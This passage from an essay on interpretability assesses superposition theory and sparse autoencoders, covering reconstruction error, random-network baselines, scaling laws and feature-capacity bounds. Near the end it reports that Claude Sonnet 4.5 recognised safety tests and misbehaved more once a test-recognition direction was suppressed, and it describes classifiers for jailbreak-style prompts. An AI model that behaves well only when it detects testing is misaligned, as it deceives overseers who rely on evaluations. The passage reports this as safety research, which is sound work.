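Engels and colleagues then looked at SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They fitted a power law with a floor to the total error and a horizontal line to the nonlinear error. The floor was higher than the line, so they divided the error into three parts.

| Part | Definition | Proposed source |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Total error above the fitted floor | Features that the SAE has not yet learned |
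| Linear error | Gap between the floor and the nonlinear error | Mostly a dense component of the activation vectors |
| Nonlinear error | What the matrix cannot predict | Mostly error that the SAE itself introduces |

On this account, Olah and Gao et al. could both be right, and there would also be a kind of error that neither had proposed.

For existing SAEs, researchers can measure the total error and split it into linearly predictable and nonlinear parts. The division between absent features and linear error depends on where the fitted curve levels off, at dictionary sizes that nobody in the study had trained. The claim that the nonlinear error will never shrink assumes that its flat trend continues beyond the sizes tested. The nonlinear share fell in some layers, which is a reason for caution about both extrapolations.

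The dense component in the table differs from the signals behind the dense latents discussed earlier. Engels and colleagues define it as not fitting into a low-dimensional subspace, so a sparse SAE cannot learn it. Dense latents span a small subspace that SAEs do learn. The two could still be related, because if an SAE learned a subspace poorly, a matrix could also predict the resulting error. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small extra channel for dense signals, which might recover such a subspace.

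### How different the two parts are

If the nonlinear error contains few missing features, it should behave differently from the predictable error. Engels and colleagues tested this in three ways.

They first repeated the squared-length test. Suppose two on-or-off features at right angles have lengths 2 and 3. The dot product with the vector (2, 3) is 4 when only the first is active, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are, which equals the squared length each time. A linear probe can therefore predict the squared length of a sum of such features perfectly, and reasonably well if the features are rare and nearly at right angles. The probe worked almost perfectly on the activation vectors, which fits assumption 1, and notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the predictable error.

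They also took one SAE whose error split about equally into the two parts and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the predictable error left 54%. A language model explained 1,000 latents from each new SAE, then used the explanations to predict when those latents would be active. Its predictions scored about five percentage points higher for the SAE trained on the predictable error.

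Finally, they added each part back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the next-token prediction loss this recovered. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size.

The differences are in the expected direction but small. An SAE explained 41% of the variance in the supposedly featureless part, compared with 46% in the other, and its latents were nearly as easy to explain. The last test does not distinguish between the explanations, because adding back any part of the error moves the reconstruction closer to the original vector, whether that part came from the network or the SAE.

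### Missing features that look nonlinear

The researchers also tested the method on artificial data. They used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activation vectors, so that they knew every feature in them. They hid some latents to imitate missing features, and added noise to the vectors to imitate a dense component and to the new reconstructions to imitate introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the amounts of noise they had added, at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error.

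The method failed when they used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions instead. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many features they hid, but it was largest when they hid an intermediate number. They suggest that random directions lack the structure of real ones.

A one-dimensional example shows how superposition can produce this failure. Feature A points up and feature B points down. They never occur together, and each is active on 5% of tokens, with value 1.

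- An SAE that has learned neither feature has an error equal to the activation vector, which a linear probe predicts perfectly.
- An SAE that has learned only A has an error of −1 when B is active and 0 otherwise. The best linear probe explains about 53% of the variance, so the method counts the other 47% as nonlinear, although the only thing missing is an ordinary feature.
- An SAE that has learned both has no error.

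Nonlinear error can therefore come from missing features, and would grow and then shrink as an SAE found more of them. Such a curve is nearly flat around its peak, so a nonlinear share that stays constant over a limited range of SAE sizes doesn't prove that the SAE introduces the error. The method worked on the more realistic artificial data, which is some evidence that this effect is small in practice. But the data came from an SAE's own latents, and if the missing features far outnumber those latents, their directions must overlap more.

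### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

If the nonlinear error came from the encoder choosing the wrong latents, a better way of choosing them should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the SAE's directions and L0 the same but replaced its encoder with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches step by step for a good combination of latents for each activation vector. The total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed.

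The encoder is therefore an unlikely source of the error. It could still come from inaccurate directions in the SAE's dictionary, or from something in the network. The researchers think gradient pursuit may mostly correct easy errors, such as reconstructions that are too short.

Engels and colleagues had more success with information from earlier in the model. At layer 20 the activation vector is the sum of the vector from layer 19 and what the next layer's components add. SAEs trained on these parts predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error at layer 20 and 6% to 10% of the total error, leaving most of the error unexplained. The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction predicted half of the nonlinear error, but they warn that this result may be misleading because the reconstruction is part of the formula that defines the nonlinear error.

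### Errors that seemed pathological

In the same year, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee replaced activation vectors in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions. This changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as moving each vector the same distance in a random direction, as measured by KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities is from another. He called the reconstruction errors pathological. They suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model relied on.

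The comparison assumes that a random direction shows what an ordinary error of that size would do. Stefan Heimersheim, working with Jake Mendel (2024), found reason to doubt this. Toy models of computation in superposition seem to need some way of suppressing small errors, so he predicted that small changes to an activation vector would have little effect. In GPT-2, rotating a vector in a random direction hardly altered the output until the angle reached about 40 degrees, while moving it towards another real activation vector had an effect sooner. If the model hardly responds to most random directions, almost any structured error will look severe by comparison.

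Heimersheim's own baseline was also flawed. The direction from a vector a to another vector a′ is a′ − a, so moving along it adds new features and also weakens the ones already present. Lee and Heimersheim, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), replaced it with a direction that does not involve the original vector. Engels and colleagues describe this direction as the difference between two random activation vectors. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors no longer had an unusually large effect. Heimersheim added a note to his earlier report saying he had become less confident in its results on directions.

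Researchers had the wrong expectation of what an ordinary error would do, much as Flamsteed had corrected wrongly for the atmosphere, so nobody had to change an assumption about networks or SAEs. The result means that SAE errors do about as much damage as other errors of the same size and a similar kind, and the GPT-4 experiment shows that this can be a lot.

### SAEs for medical text

A feature that is too rare to find in general text may be common in text about one subject. If Olah is right, an SAE trained only on that subject should find features that a general SAE of the same size misses. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They mention a gap similar to the one Olah described. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million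 latents had features for only about 60% of them. (According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of that SAE's latents were ever active.)

The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size, and the model made better predictions from the medical SAEs' reconstructions. The medical latents included one for infectious mononucleosis and one for taste sensations, while typical latents from a Gemma Scope SAE responded to words such as "often" or "a" and "an".

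This supports the idea that general SAEs leave out learnable features, but it doesn't distinguish between the explanations for the floor. An SAE with a limited number of latents should do better on narrower text whatever else the activation vectors contain. This text was particularly narrow, since about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from one collection of entrance-exam questions, and all of them had the same format.

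O'Neill and colleagues repeated the probes and found that the medical SAEs had a smaller but less predictable error, with a higher nonlinear share. They measured that share against the variance of the activation vectors, not against the total error, so the nonlinear error grew relative to the vectors even as the total error shrank. As a hypothetical example, the total error could fall from 30% to 20% of that variance while the nonlinear part rises from 12% to 14%.

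The three-part account predicts that finding more features will shrink the predictable error and leave the nonlinear error in place. This is roughly what happened, but the account doesn't explain why the nonlinear error rose. The result also casts some doubt on O'Neill and colleagues' conclusion that SAEs of reasonable size can learn every feature a subject requires, because nobody knows whether the remaining error contains features.

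There is little newer evidence. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), one author's research log, reports that at fixed sparsity the share of variance explained can rise with scale while the model's predictions from the reconstructions get worse. The log attributes the rise to growing variance in the activation vectors. For example, if the variance grows from 100 to 400 while the squared error doubles from 20 to 40, the share explained rises from 80% to 90%. The author does not regard this as evidence of a hard limit on interpretability, but the result suggests that a floor in one measure of error need not be a floor in another.

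### The four questions for the reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues had expected no error floor, for a reason unrelated to superposition. The superposition hypothesis gives another reason to expect none. In the toy model, the activation vector is exactly the sum of its features, so an SAE that recovered all of them would leave no error.

Each response revised something different. Olah kept all seven assumptions but put the number of features so high that no existing SAE could count as good enough under assumption 7. Gao and colleagues added a component that is not sparse. Engels and colleagues accepted both changes and also proposed that SAEs introduce errors of their own. To do so they adopted the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis. No counterexample can overturn this version, because it allows the activation vector to contain noise, onions or anything else that does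 not fit into a small subspace, in addition to linear features.

Olah's proposal predicts that larger SAEs will keep finding rarer features. It also allows that some features are too rare for any SAE to find, so a failure to find them would not count against it, just as the cosmic dust in Lakatos's story explained why no one could see the predicted planet. A riskier prediction is possible because Anthropic researchers had found that how often a concept occurs in the training data predicts whether an SAE has a latent for it. A coffee shop that appears in the data as often as a neighbourhood with a latent should therefore usually have a latent too. If such shops mostly lacked one, that would count against the idea that each place has its own feature.

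Engels and colleagues' division of the error did yield new predictions. The two measured parts differed as they expected, but by narrow margins. The medical SAEs then reduced only the predictable part, which is better confirmation because it came from another team with different SAEs. This supports a theory of what SAEs fail to rebuild, but it doesn't show that a network has more features than dimensions, a claim that Olah's argument still bases on counting coffee shops.

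A much larger SAE would help decide between the two original explanations. If rare features make up nearly all of the missing part, the error of a fully trained SAE on GPT-4 with 32 active latents should eventually fall below the fitted floor of 20%. If the missing part is mostly dense, the error should level off at that floor. Memorisation could also push the error below the floor, so researchers would have to check that the new latents respond to recognisable things in text outside the SAE's training data.

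## What superposition predicted before the evidence came in

The revisions described so far led to new predictions about language models and SAEs, but few of those predictions depended on superposition. Lakatos would not have condemned a programme for that alone. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and an amateur astronomer in Saxony saw it that Christmas. For much of the time in between, Newtonians could not account for part of the Moon's motion, but a programme that predicts a comet's return half a century ahead can reasonably leave some observations unexplained.

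Superposition could earn the same kind of credit if its narrow core, the claims that features add and that there are more features than dimensions, led to a surprising prediction that came true.

### Interpretable directions from sparse dictionaries

Elhage and colleagues' September 2022 paper implied that dictionary learning should recover a network's features from its activation vectors. Since features are properties of the input, people should be able to tell what the recovered directions mean. This prediction could have failed, because dictionary learning always returns some directions, and they might have been as hard to interpret as neurons.

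In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that SAEs could recover the known features of artificial data. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared as a preprint in September 2023, and Bricken and colleagues' study came out a few weeks later. Both found latents in real language models that were much easier to interpret than neurons. Supporters think these experiments confirmed a prediction of the theory. Lewis Smith, who has argued against the stronger versions of the hypothesis, also thinks this sequence of prediction and experiment was very good science.

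The prediction was less new than this history suggests. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues learned a sparse dictionary from a transformer's activation vectors and read through the text that activated each entry. Their title described the vectors as a "linear superposition" of factors. Work on SAEs went much further, but by Lakatos's first definition the basic result was partly known before the toy model existed.

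The success is also evidence for only part of the programme's core. Smith's essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two theories behind this research. The first is that networks represent many variables as directions, and the second is that they can hold more such directions than they have dimensions. An SAE can work where the second doesn't apply, as it did on the independent features in Chanin and colleagues' toy experiment, where the features did not need to overlap.

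### SAEs trained on random networks

If interpretable latents are evidence of what a network has learned, an SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing should not find them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by comparing five versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

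| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | All weights except those that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores |
| Re-randomised throughout | All weights |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they stood before training began |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but a token gets a new random vector each time it occurs |

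For the re-randomised versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. They trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 latents active per token, and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in various passages were the ones where the latent was active.

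The noise control scored close to chance, while the trained and randomised versions scored well above it and were often hard to tell apart, especially in the largest model. Reconstruction measures showed the same pattern. The result held when the researchers varied the number of latents and the sparsity, and when they used a billion training tokens for two of the models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active latents per token reconstructed the vectors much worse, but its interpretability scores hardly changed. High interpretability scores therefore seem easy to get.

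Part of the explanation is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and an SAE can assign latents to single tokens. The largest Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its SAE has about 262,000 latents, or about five for every token. Among the latents that Heap and colleagues show from the randomised models, one responds to "trainers", one to "papers" and one to "Stark". A person can easily explain such latents even though the network has learned nothing.

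Heap and colleagues suggest two ways a random network's activations could come to have sparse structure. The network may preserve structure already in the input. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values, then multiplying by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse values but different directions. The network may also create sparse structure that the input lacks. When the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network with a ReLU, SAEs reconstructed the output from few latents almost as well when the input was plain noise as when it contained sparse features. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

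Two earlier comparisons did find a difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which agrees with the result for the smallest Pythia model, where the randomised versions scored lower. Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that a concept in text, such as "serendipitous", is usually rare, whereas a useful concept in chess need not be. If they are right, the interpretable latents in random language models come largely from the text.

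Training makes a difference that the scores don't reflect. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Some latents in the trained model responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. In the randomised models, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation tended to be.

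SAEs can find things that a network has learned, and Heap and colleagues explicitly say they don't deny this. But the original prediction was that the latents would be interpretable, and a rival account predicts that too, because text is sparse and a network that gives each token a fixed vector will pass on some of that sparsity. Latents for abstract topics, and interventions like the one on the Arabic latent, are better evidence because the rival account gives no reason to expect them.

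Later work has made the test stricter by randomising the SAE as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs beat random baselines. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which SAEs with nearly random directions scored close to fully trained ones, which raises the same doubt about the evaluations.

### How fast the loss falls with width

Larger language models predict text better, and the improvement follows a smooth curve called a scaling law. Researchers had measured these laws by 2020, so a later theory that explains them gets no credit under Lakatos's first definition. Superposition may still pass Worrall's test, because Elhage and colleagues did not use scaling laws to build the toy model.

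Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived such a law from a version of the toy model in which features differ in frequency. They trained it with 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition with a training term that either shrank the feature directions or pushed their lengths towards 1.

With little superposition, the model stores about as many features as it has dimensions, m, and ignores the rest. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), so the exponent depends only on the data.

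With strong superposition, the model stores every feature and the loss comes from interference:

1. As in the calculation for dense features, an active feature adds a squared error to every other feature's readout, in proportion to the squared overlap of their directions.
2. Shi and colleagues' lower bound on the total squared overlap, divided by the number of pairs, gives an average of at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) for n directions of length 1.
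3. When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m. For 50,000 directions it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000.
4. A negative bias can remove much of the interference, but it has to be about as large as a typical overlap, 1/√m. It lowers the active feature's readout by the same amount, which again gives a squared error of about 1/m.

Doubling the width m should therefore halve this part of the loss, almost regardless of how common the features are. In the simulations, the loss fell as 1/m^α, with α equal to 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency patterns. The rule breaks down when the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls off faster than about 1/i^1.5. Only about m²/2 directions can stay nearly at right angles, and in that case the remaining features dominate the loss. Liu and colleagues found this breakdown in simulations and did not derive where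 it begins.

For real models they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the rows of the unembedding matrix as the directions. They examined four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. To compare losses, they fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the loss that no increase in size removes, partly because language is unpredictable, and differs between model families and test texts. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results on the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06.

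These exponents are close to 1, though each falls below it by about twice its stated margin of error. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/i^α, where i is the token's rank and α is close to 1. If a model with 1,000 dimensions stored only the 1,000 most common of 50,000 tokens, doubling its width would therefore cut the loss from ignored tokens by about 18%. The theory based on strong superposition predicts a 50% cut, and an exponent of 0.91 gives 47%. Defenders of the account in which models store only the most common features could match this by choosing a different α for some more abstract kind of feature, but they would have to fit α to the result, whereas the strong superposition theory derives its exponent of 1 from the geometry.

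The overlaps between rows are weaker evidence than the losses, although they are the closest this study comes to directly measuring interference in a trained language model. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the best possible arrangement is only 2% better than random, so a rough fit to 1/m is little evidence of what training has done. Some overlap is also unavoidable, because 50,000 rows cannot all be orthogonal in 1,000 dimensions.

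Rival derivations give the same exponent. If many parameters do the same job independently, with some noise, averaging over them also gives an error that falls as 1/width. Liu and colleagues argue that this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task requires, whereas language models have far more to represent than their dimensions can hold.

A bigger gap is that the toy model has no transformer layers. Real models also lose accuracy by processing text imperfectly, and wider models are usually deeper too. The researchers assume that developers choose depth and width to keep the two kinds of loss roughly in balance, in which case both would fall at about the same rate. They also don't explain why language models reach strong superposition. The toy model's explanation doesn't carry over, because nobody trains language models with the term that produced strong superposition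 there.

The theory makes some predictions beyond the known scaling laws. Liu and colleagues expect training methods that encourage superposition to let smaller models match larger ones. They cite nGPT, which fixes the lengths of its vectors and trains faster, but that result predates their explanation. They also expect a different scaling law for models above about 70 billion parameters, which developers have tended to make deeper instead of wider. A family of models that varied only in width would test the main claim most directly.

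### How many features a layer can store and read

The toy model gave only a rough idea of how many features a real layer could hold. In February 2026, Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng proved limits on that number for the case where features must be both stored and read linearly (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*).

Suppose that there are m features, that at most k are active at once, and that their values lie between −1 and 1. The features add as in assumption 1, with feature i stored along the direction aᵢ. To read feature i, the next layer takes the dot product of the activation vector with a readout direction bᵢ, and the answer must be within ε of the true value for every possible combination of k features. The number of dimensions d must then be at least

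C (k²/log k) log(m/k)

and C′ k² log m is enough, where C and C′ depend only on ε. Because m appears inside a logarithm, a layer can store exponentially many features. But the number of active features is expensive. Doubling k requires about four times as many dimensions, compared with about twice as many if a decoder may use any method, as in compressed sensing.

The sufficient number of dimensions comes from choosing directions with overlaps below ε/k, so that the error from k active features cannot exceed ε. Random directions meet this condition if there are enough dimensions.

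The proof for the necessary number starts from the table of all dot products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal has to be close to 1, and its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most d. A low-rank table with such a diagonal must have some large off-diagonal entries, and so must the part of the table for any sizeable subset of the features. A theorem about graphs then shows that at least one readout direction receives interference from 2k features. At least k of these push the readout the same way, so activating those k together produces an error larger than ε.

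Adding a ReLU and a bias improves the limit by at most a constant factor. This is compatible with the toy model, where a network without the ReLU dropped most of its features, because the two results use different measures of error. Garg and colleagues require only that each readout be within ε, while the toy model's loss adds up the squared errors of all the features. If a million readouts are each wrong by 0.1, they meet the per-readout requirement when ε is 0.2, but their total squared error is 10,000.

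The proof also uses separate directions for storing a feature and reading it. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. The readout directions (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both perfectly. Features can therefore point in similar directions without interfering, as long as each is at right angles to the others' readouts. Garg and colleagues show that a layer can store exponentially many features with nearly parallel directions if their vectors can be long enough. So clusters of related directions don't conflict with linear representation, and the toy model's expectation that directions spread out depends partly on its using the same matrix to store and read features.

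A model that met all the assumptions could not violate the bound, which is a theorem. But the proof leaves C unspecified, so no one can calculate the limit for a particular model and compare it with a count of features. The construction with random directions does give definite numbers. With a million features, k of them active, and an error below one half, it needs about 221k² dimensions. Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions therefore guarantee accurate readouts for only three active features, whereas SAEs typically use dozens of latents per token.

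This is less alarming than it sounds, because the guarantee covers combinations of features that may never occur in text. Suppose the features have random directions, all active features have value 1, and a readout above one half counts as "present". With k features active in d dimensions, the false readout of an absent feature is typically about √(k/d). With 20 features active in 2,304 dimensions, about one input in 25 has a false positive among the million features. With 60 active, the average input has nearly 1,000 false positives. A higher cutoff would remove many of these but miss more of the features that are present.

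A model with a million features and 60 active at once would therefore need something better than random directions and a single linear readout. It could rely on some features never occurring together, use several layers to clean up the interference, or leave most features unread at a given layer. Each of these drops one of Garg and colleagues' assumptions. A feature count above the limit would therefore be evidence against those assumptions, most likely the one about every possible combination, before it was evidence against superposition. The result shows that assumptions 1 and 2 are compatible even when a single linear step has to read the features, but not that any network satisfies them.

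Superposition also predicts that readouts get worse as more features become active, and this prediction is easier to test. Researchers could check whether linear probes for a fixed set of properties make larger errors on text that combines many properties than on text that combines few. By contrast, features at right angles, read along their own directions, would not interfere with each other however many were active.

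### Did anyone need to look inside a model?

In an online exchange about what interpretability had achieved, one commenter objected that people would have expected, and did expect, two of its best-supported claims without examining any model. The claims were that neurons don't each do one thing and that a transformer's activation vectors represent more things than they have dimensions. The commenter thought that noticing that transformers work at all was enough to expect the second claim.

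This is a good objection to counting assumption 2 as a prediction. Elhage and colleagues argued for the assumption partly by comparing the number of people a model knows about with its number of neurons. Lakatos required a new fact to be improbable in light of what people already knew, and a claim that follows from such a comparison is not improbable in that sense.

Superposition is a stronger claim than that a network represents more things than it has dimensions. Sixteen numbers that are each 0 or 1 have 65,536 combinations, enough to represent that many things with one direction for each of 16 features and no overlap. But such a code can fail when things occur together. With two such numbers, suppose B is (0, 1), C is (1, 0) and D is (1, 1). The sum of B and C is D, so the code cannot distinguish B and C together from D alone. Under superposition, a later layer can usually still read several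 features at once because few of them are active. This claim could be false, and the fact that transformers work does not establish it.

Another participant conceded part of the argument but defended the evidence for sparsity, noting that SAEs produce more interpretable directions than PCA, which does not use sparsity. This participant would have expected PCA to do better on the most important features, even if superposition occurs. The first commenter agreed that the result was not entirely predictable, but pointed out that each SAE latent accounts for a tiny part of what the model does and that there are far more latents than principal components. Someone with limited time might therefore explain more of a model by studying the components.

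Heap and colleagues' control also weakens the defence, because at least some of the sparsity comes from the text and the randomly chosen weights. The defence still has some support, because the trained models had interpretable latents whose activations were spread over many tokens, while the models with random weights mostly did not.

### Which assumptions gain from this

The discovery that sparse dictionaries give interpretable directions comes closest to being a successful advance prediction by the programme. Elhage and colleagues proposed the method before anyone had tried SAEs on a language model, and it worked, although Yun and colleagues had come close to the method earlier and a random network can produce part of the effect. The result mainly supports assumption 1, that features add, and assumption 3, that they are rarely active. It doesn't support assumption 2, because the method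 would also work if there were fewer features than dimensions.

The scaling result is the best evidence for assumption 2, since the 1/m law only appears in the toy model when features far outnumber dimensions. The scaling was already known, but the derivation did not use it, and the predicted exponent is close to the observed one. But the evidence concerns tokens at the model's output, where the shape of the output matrix already guarantees more tokens than dimensions. It does not extend to the millions of abstract features that SAE researchers hope to find in the middle layers.

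None of these results supports assumptions 4 to 7. Contrary to expectation, larger SAEs have so far not converged on one list of features, and the successful predictions about calendar geometry came from word statistics. By Lakatos's criteria, the narrow core has made some empirical progress, more on addition and sparsity than on the claim that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

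## Whether researchers use superposition as a theory or as a description

The idea that a network's features add together and outnumber its dimensions has had some success as a theory, but many researchers now use its vocabulary without relying on the theory being true. They talk about features, directions and sparsity because these words help them describe what happens in a network. Both uses are legitimate, but evidence bears on them differently.

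Fourier analysis can represent any sound recording as a sum of sine waves, so no recording could refute it. It is a way of describing sounds, not a theory about them, and engineers judge it by how useful it is. The claim that three tuning forks made a particular recording is a theory, because a strong fourth frequency would refute it.

The claim that activation vectors are sums of directions rules out nothing, because some sum of directions fits any activation vector, as the toy model's pentagon showed. A stricter claim, that every GPT-4 activation vector is a sum of at most 32 directions from a list of 131,000 with less than 10% of the variance left over, rules out a great deal. It also looks false, since the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their SAEs puts the leftover share at 42%, though a better-trained SAE might leave less. A defender can save the claim by raising any of the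 three numbers. Defenders who are always willing to do this are using superposition as a description rather than a theory.

### Smith's argument against the strong claim

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind raised this worry in his 2024 essay on the "strong feature hypothesis". He distinguished the weak claim that networks represent some things as directions from the strong claim that they represent everything this way, and he called the weak claim well supported. When some readers doubted even that, he explained that he meant only that people can often find examples, and admitted that this amounts to saying that networks represent at least one thing as a direction.

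SAE users often also assume that each direction stands for one thing a person can understand in isolation, which Smith calls the monosemanticity assumption. If both this and the strong claim are true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a network. The plan to make a network safe by listing its features and checking each one depends on that description being complete. Smith thought few researchers would explicitly defend the two claims together, but that their methods relied on both. For example, researchers rate an SAE by how easily people can explain its latents from the text that activates them.

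He gave several reasons for doubt. There may be no natural list of simple concepts, since it is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of "greyhound" and all the other breeds. A network may also need internal quantities that correspond to nothing in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter. If a network did the same, its counter could have its own direction, which no collection of example texts would explain.

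A latent's meaning may also depend on where the network uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. But the texts that most strongly activated many of these latents suggested a more specific meaning.

Smith's most general argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. Suppose a chess player works out where a knight can go by consulting a mental board and a mental rule. Applying the rule to the mental board is the original task again, so at some point there must be machinery that does the job without consulting a rule. Smith's other example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. If a long search gives one move a better average score than another, the program as a whole prefers that move, but the reason may not be written down in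 any part of it.

Olah estimated the number of missing features from what Claude knows, such as the names of coffee shops. That inference fails if a network can know something tacitly.

### Epicycles

One reader of the essay asked whether any experiment could distinguish between the strong claim being false and it being true but with features people can't understand. Smith answered that a structure that clearly has a function in the network but does not fit the feature model, such as the weekday circle, would count against the strong claim. He said someone could perhaps restate the circle in terms of one-dimensional features "by adding a lot of epicycles", but he would treat the need to do so as evidence against independent one-dimensional features.

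Epicycles were the small circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' main circles to match their observed paths. Enough circles added in this way can reproduce almost any closed path. The comparison with superposition is exact in one respect, because researchers can always restate an observation in terms of directions if there is no limit on the number of directions.

Smith also described an easier way to rescue the theory, which is to define "feature" more vaguely, and called it "a common move". This criticism fits some of the revisions better than others. Olah's redefinition of "linear" is wider than the 2022 one, but it still rules out the onion representations of small recurrent networks. The weak claim that Engels and colleagues fell back on when they divided up the reconstruction error rules out almost nothing.

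Another reader suggested that the neuron layers of a transformer are a plain counterexample because they are nonlinear. Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. He traced the opposite view to the toy models, which introduced the idea that a neuron layer approximately manipulates directions and that whatever does not fit behaves like noise. This version can be tested, since it implies that researchers should be able to discard the leftovers without much harm to the model's performance. Replacing GPT-4's activation vectors with SAE reconstructions did a lot of harm. That counts against the claim unless the leftovers consist mostly of directions that the SAE missed, and the work on reconstruction error did not settle whether they do.

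In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He now thinks the regress was probably always fatal to versions that include monosemanticity. His reason is that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to understand the feature. He finds it more defensible to say that directions are the network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, but he is still sceptical of that.

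The regress seems to show slightly less than this. It shows that a list of features cannot fully explain a network, since something has to act on the features. But the weights can do this while every value passed from layer to layer is a direction, so the regress does not affect assumptions 1 and 2.

### Keeping the tool without the strong claim

Olah doubted his own definitions in the issue of *Circuits Updates* where he redefined "linear", but he argued that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive". Newton's first models of the planets are a good precedent. Still, Olah treated features as more than a manner of speaking. In the same update, he compared dictionary learning to a telescope that had so far shown only the brightest stars, and that comparison works only if the stars exist. Smith took a figure from that update as a plain statement of the strong claim.

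Statements from 2025 and 2026 are more detached. The Google DeepMind team had hoped that SAEs would help with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of which used tricks to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the classifiers on a separate set of about 3,900 prompts that used different tricks.

A linear probe on the activation vectors was nearly perfect on both the training set and the new tricks. A probe limited to one SAE latent failed even on the training set. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training set but did clearly worse on the new tricks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

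Smith and colleagues offered several explanations. The model may have no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE was working as intended and the probe had combined many concepts. Or the concept may exist and the SAE had failed to learn it. Superposition is compatible with either explanation, so the result counted against the SAE but not against the theory. The team also said it was unclear to them whether a set of "true concepts" exists.

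SAEs did help in one respect, because their latents revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before comparing the probes. Otherwise the linear probes might have learned the formatting. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could spot such flaws in a dataset about as well.

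By December 2025 the team had made this attitude a policy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposed judging methods by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, since nobody knew what a lower but still substantial error meant. They still recommend SAEs for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about a given person. When the target is already known, they think it is better to build a dataset for it.

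Their main example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activation vectors, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

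The episode is good evidence for the weak claim, because it shows a direction that controls something important. That result doesn't depend on whether features outnumber dimensions, so it is not evidence on that question. It is fair to judge a tool by its usefulness, but a useful theory can still be wrong. Epicycles gave astronomers usable predictions for well over a thousand years, although planets do not move that way. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made the converse point that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

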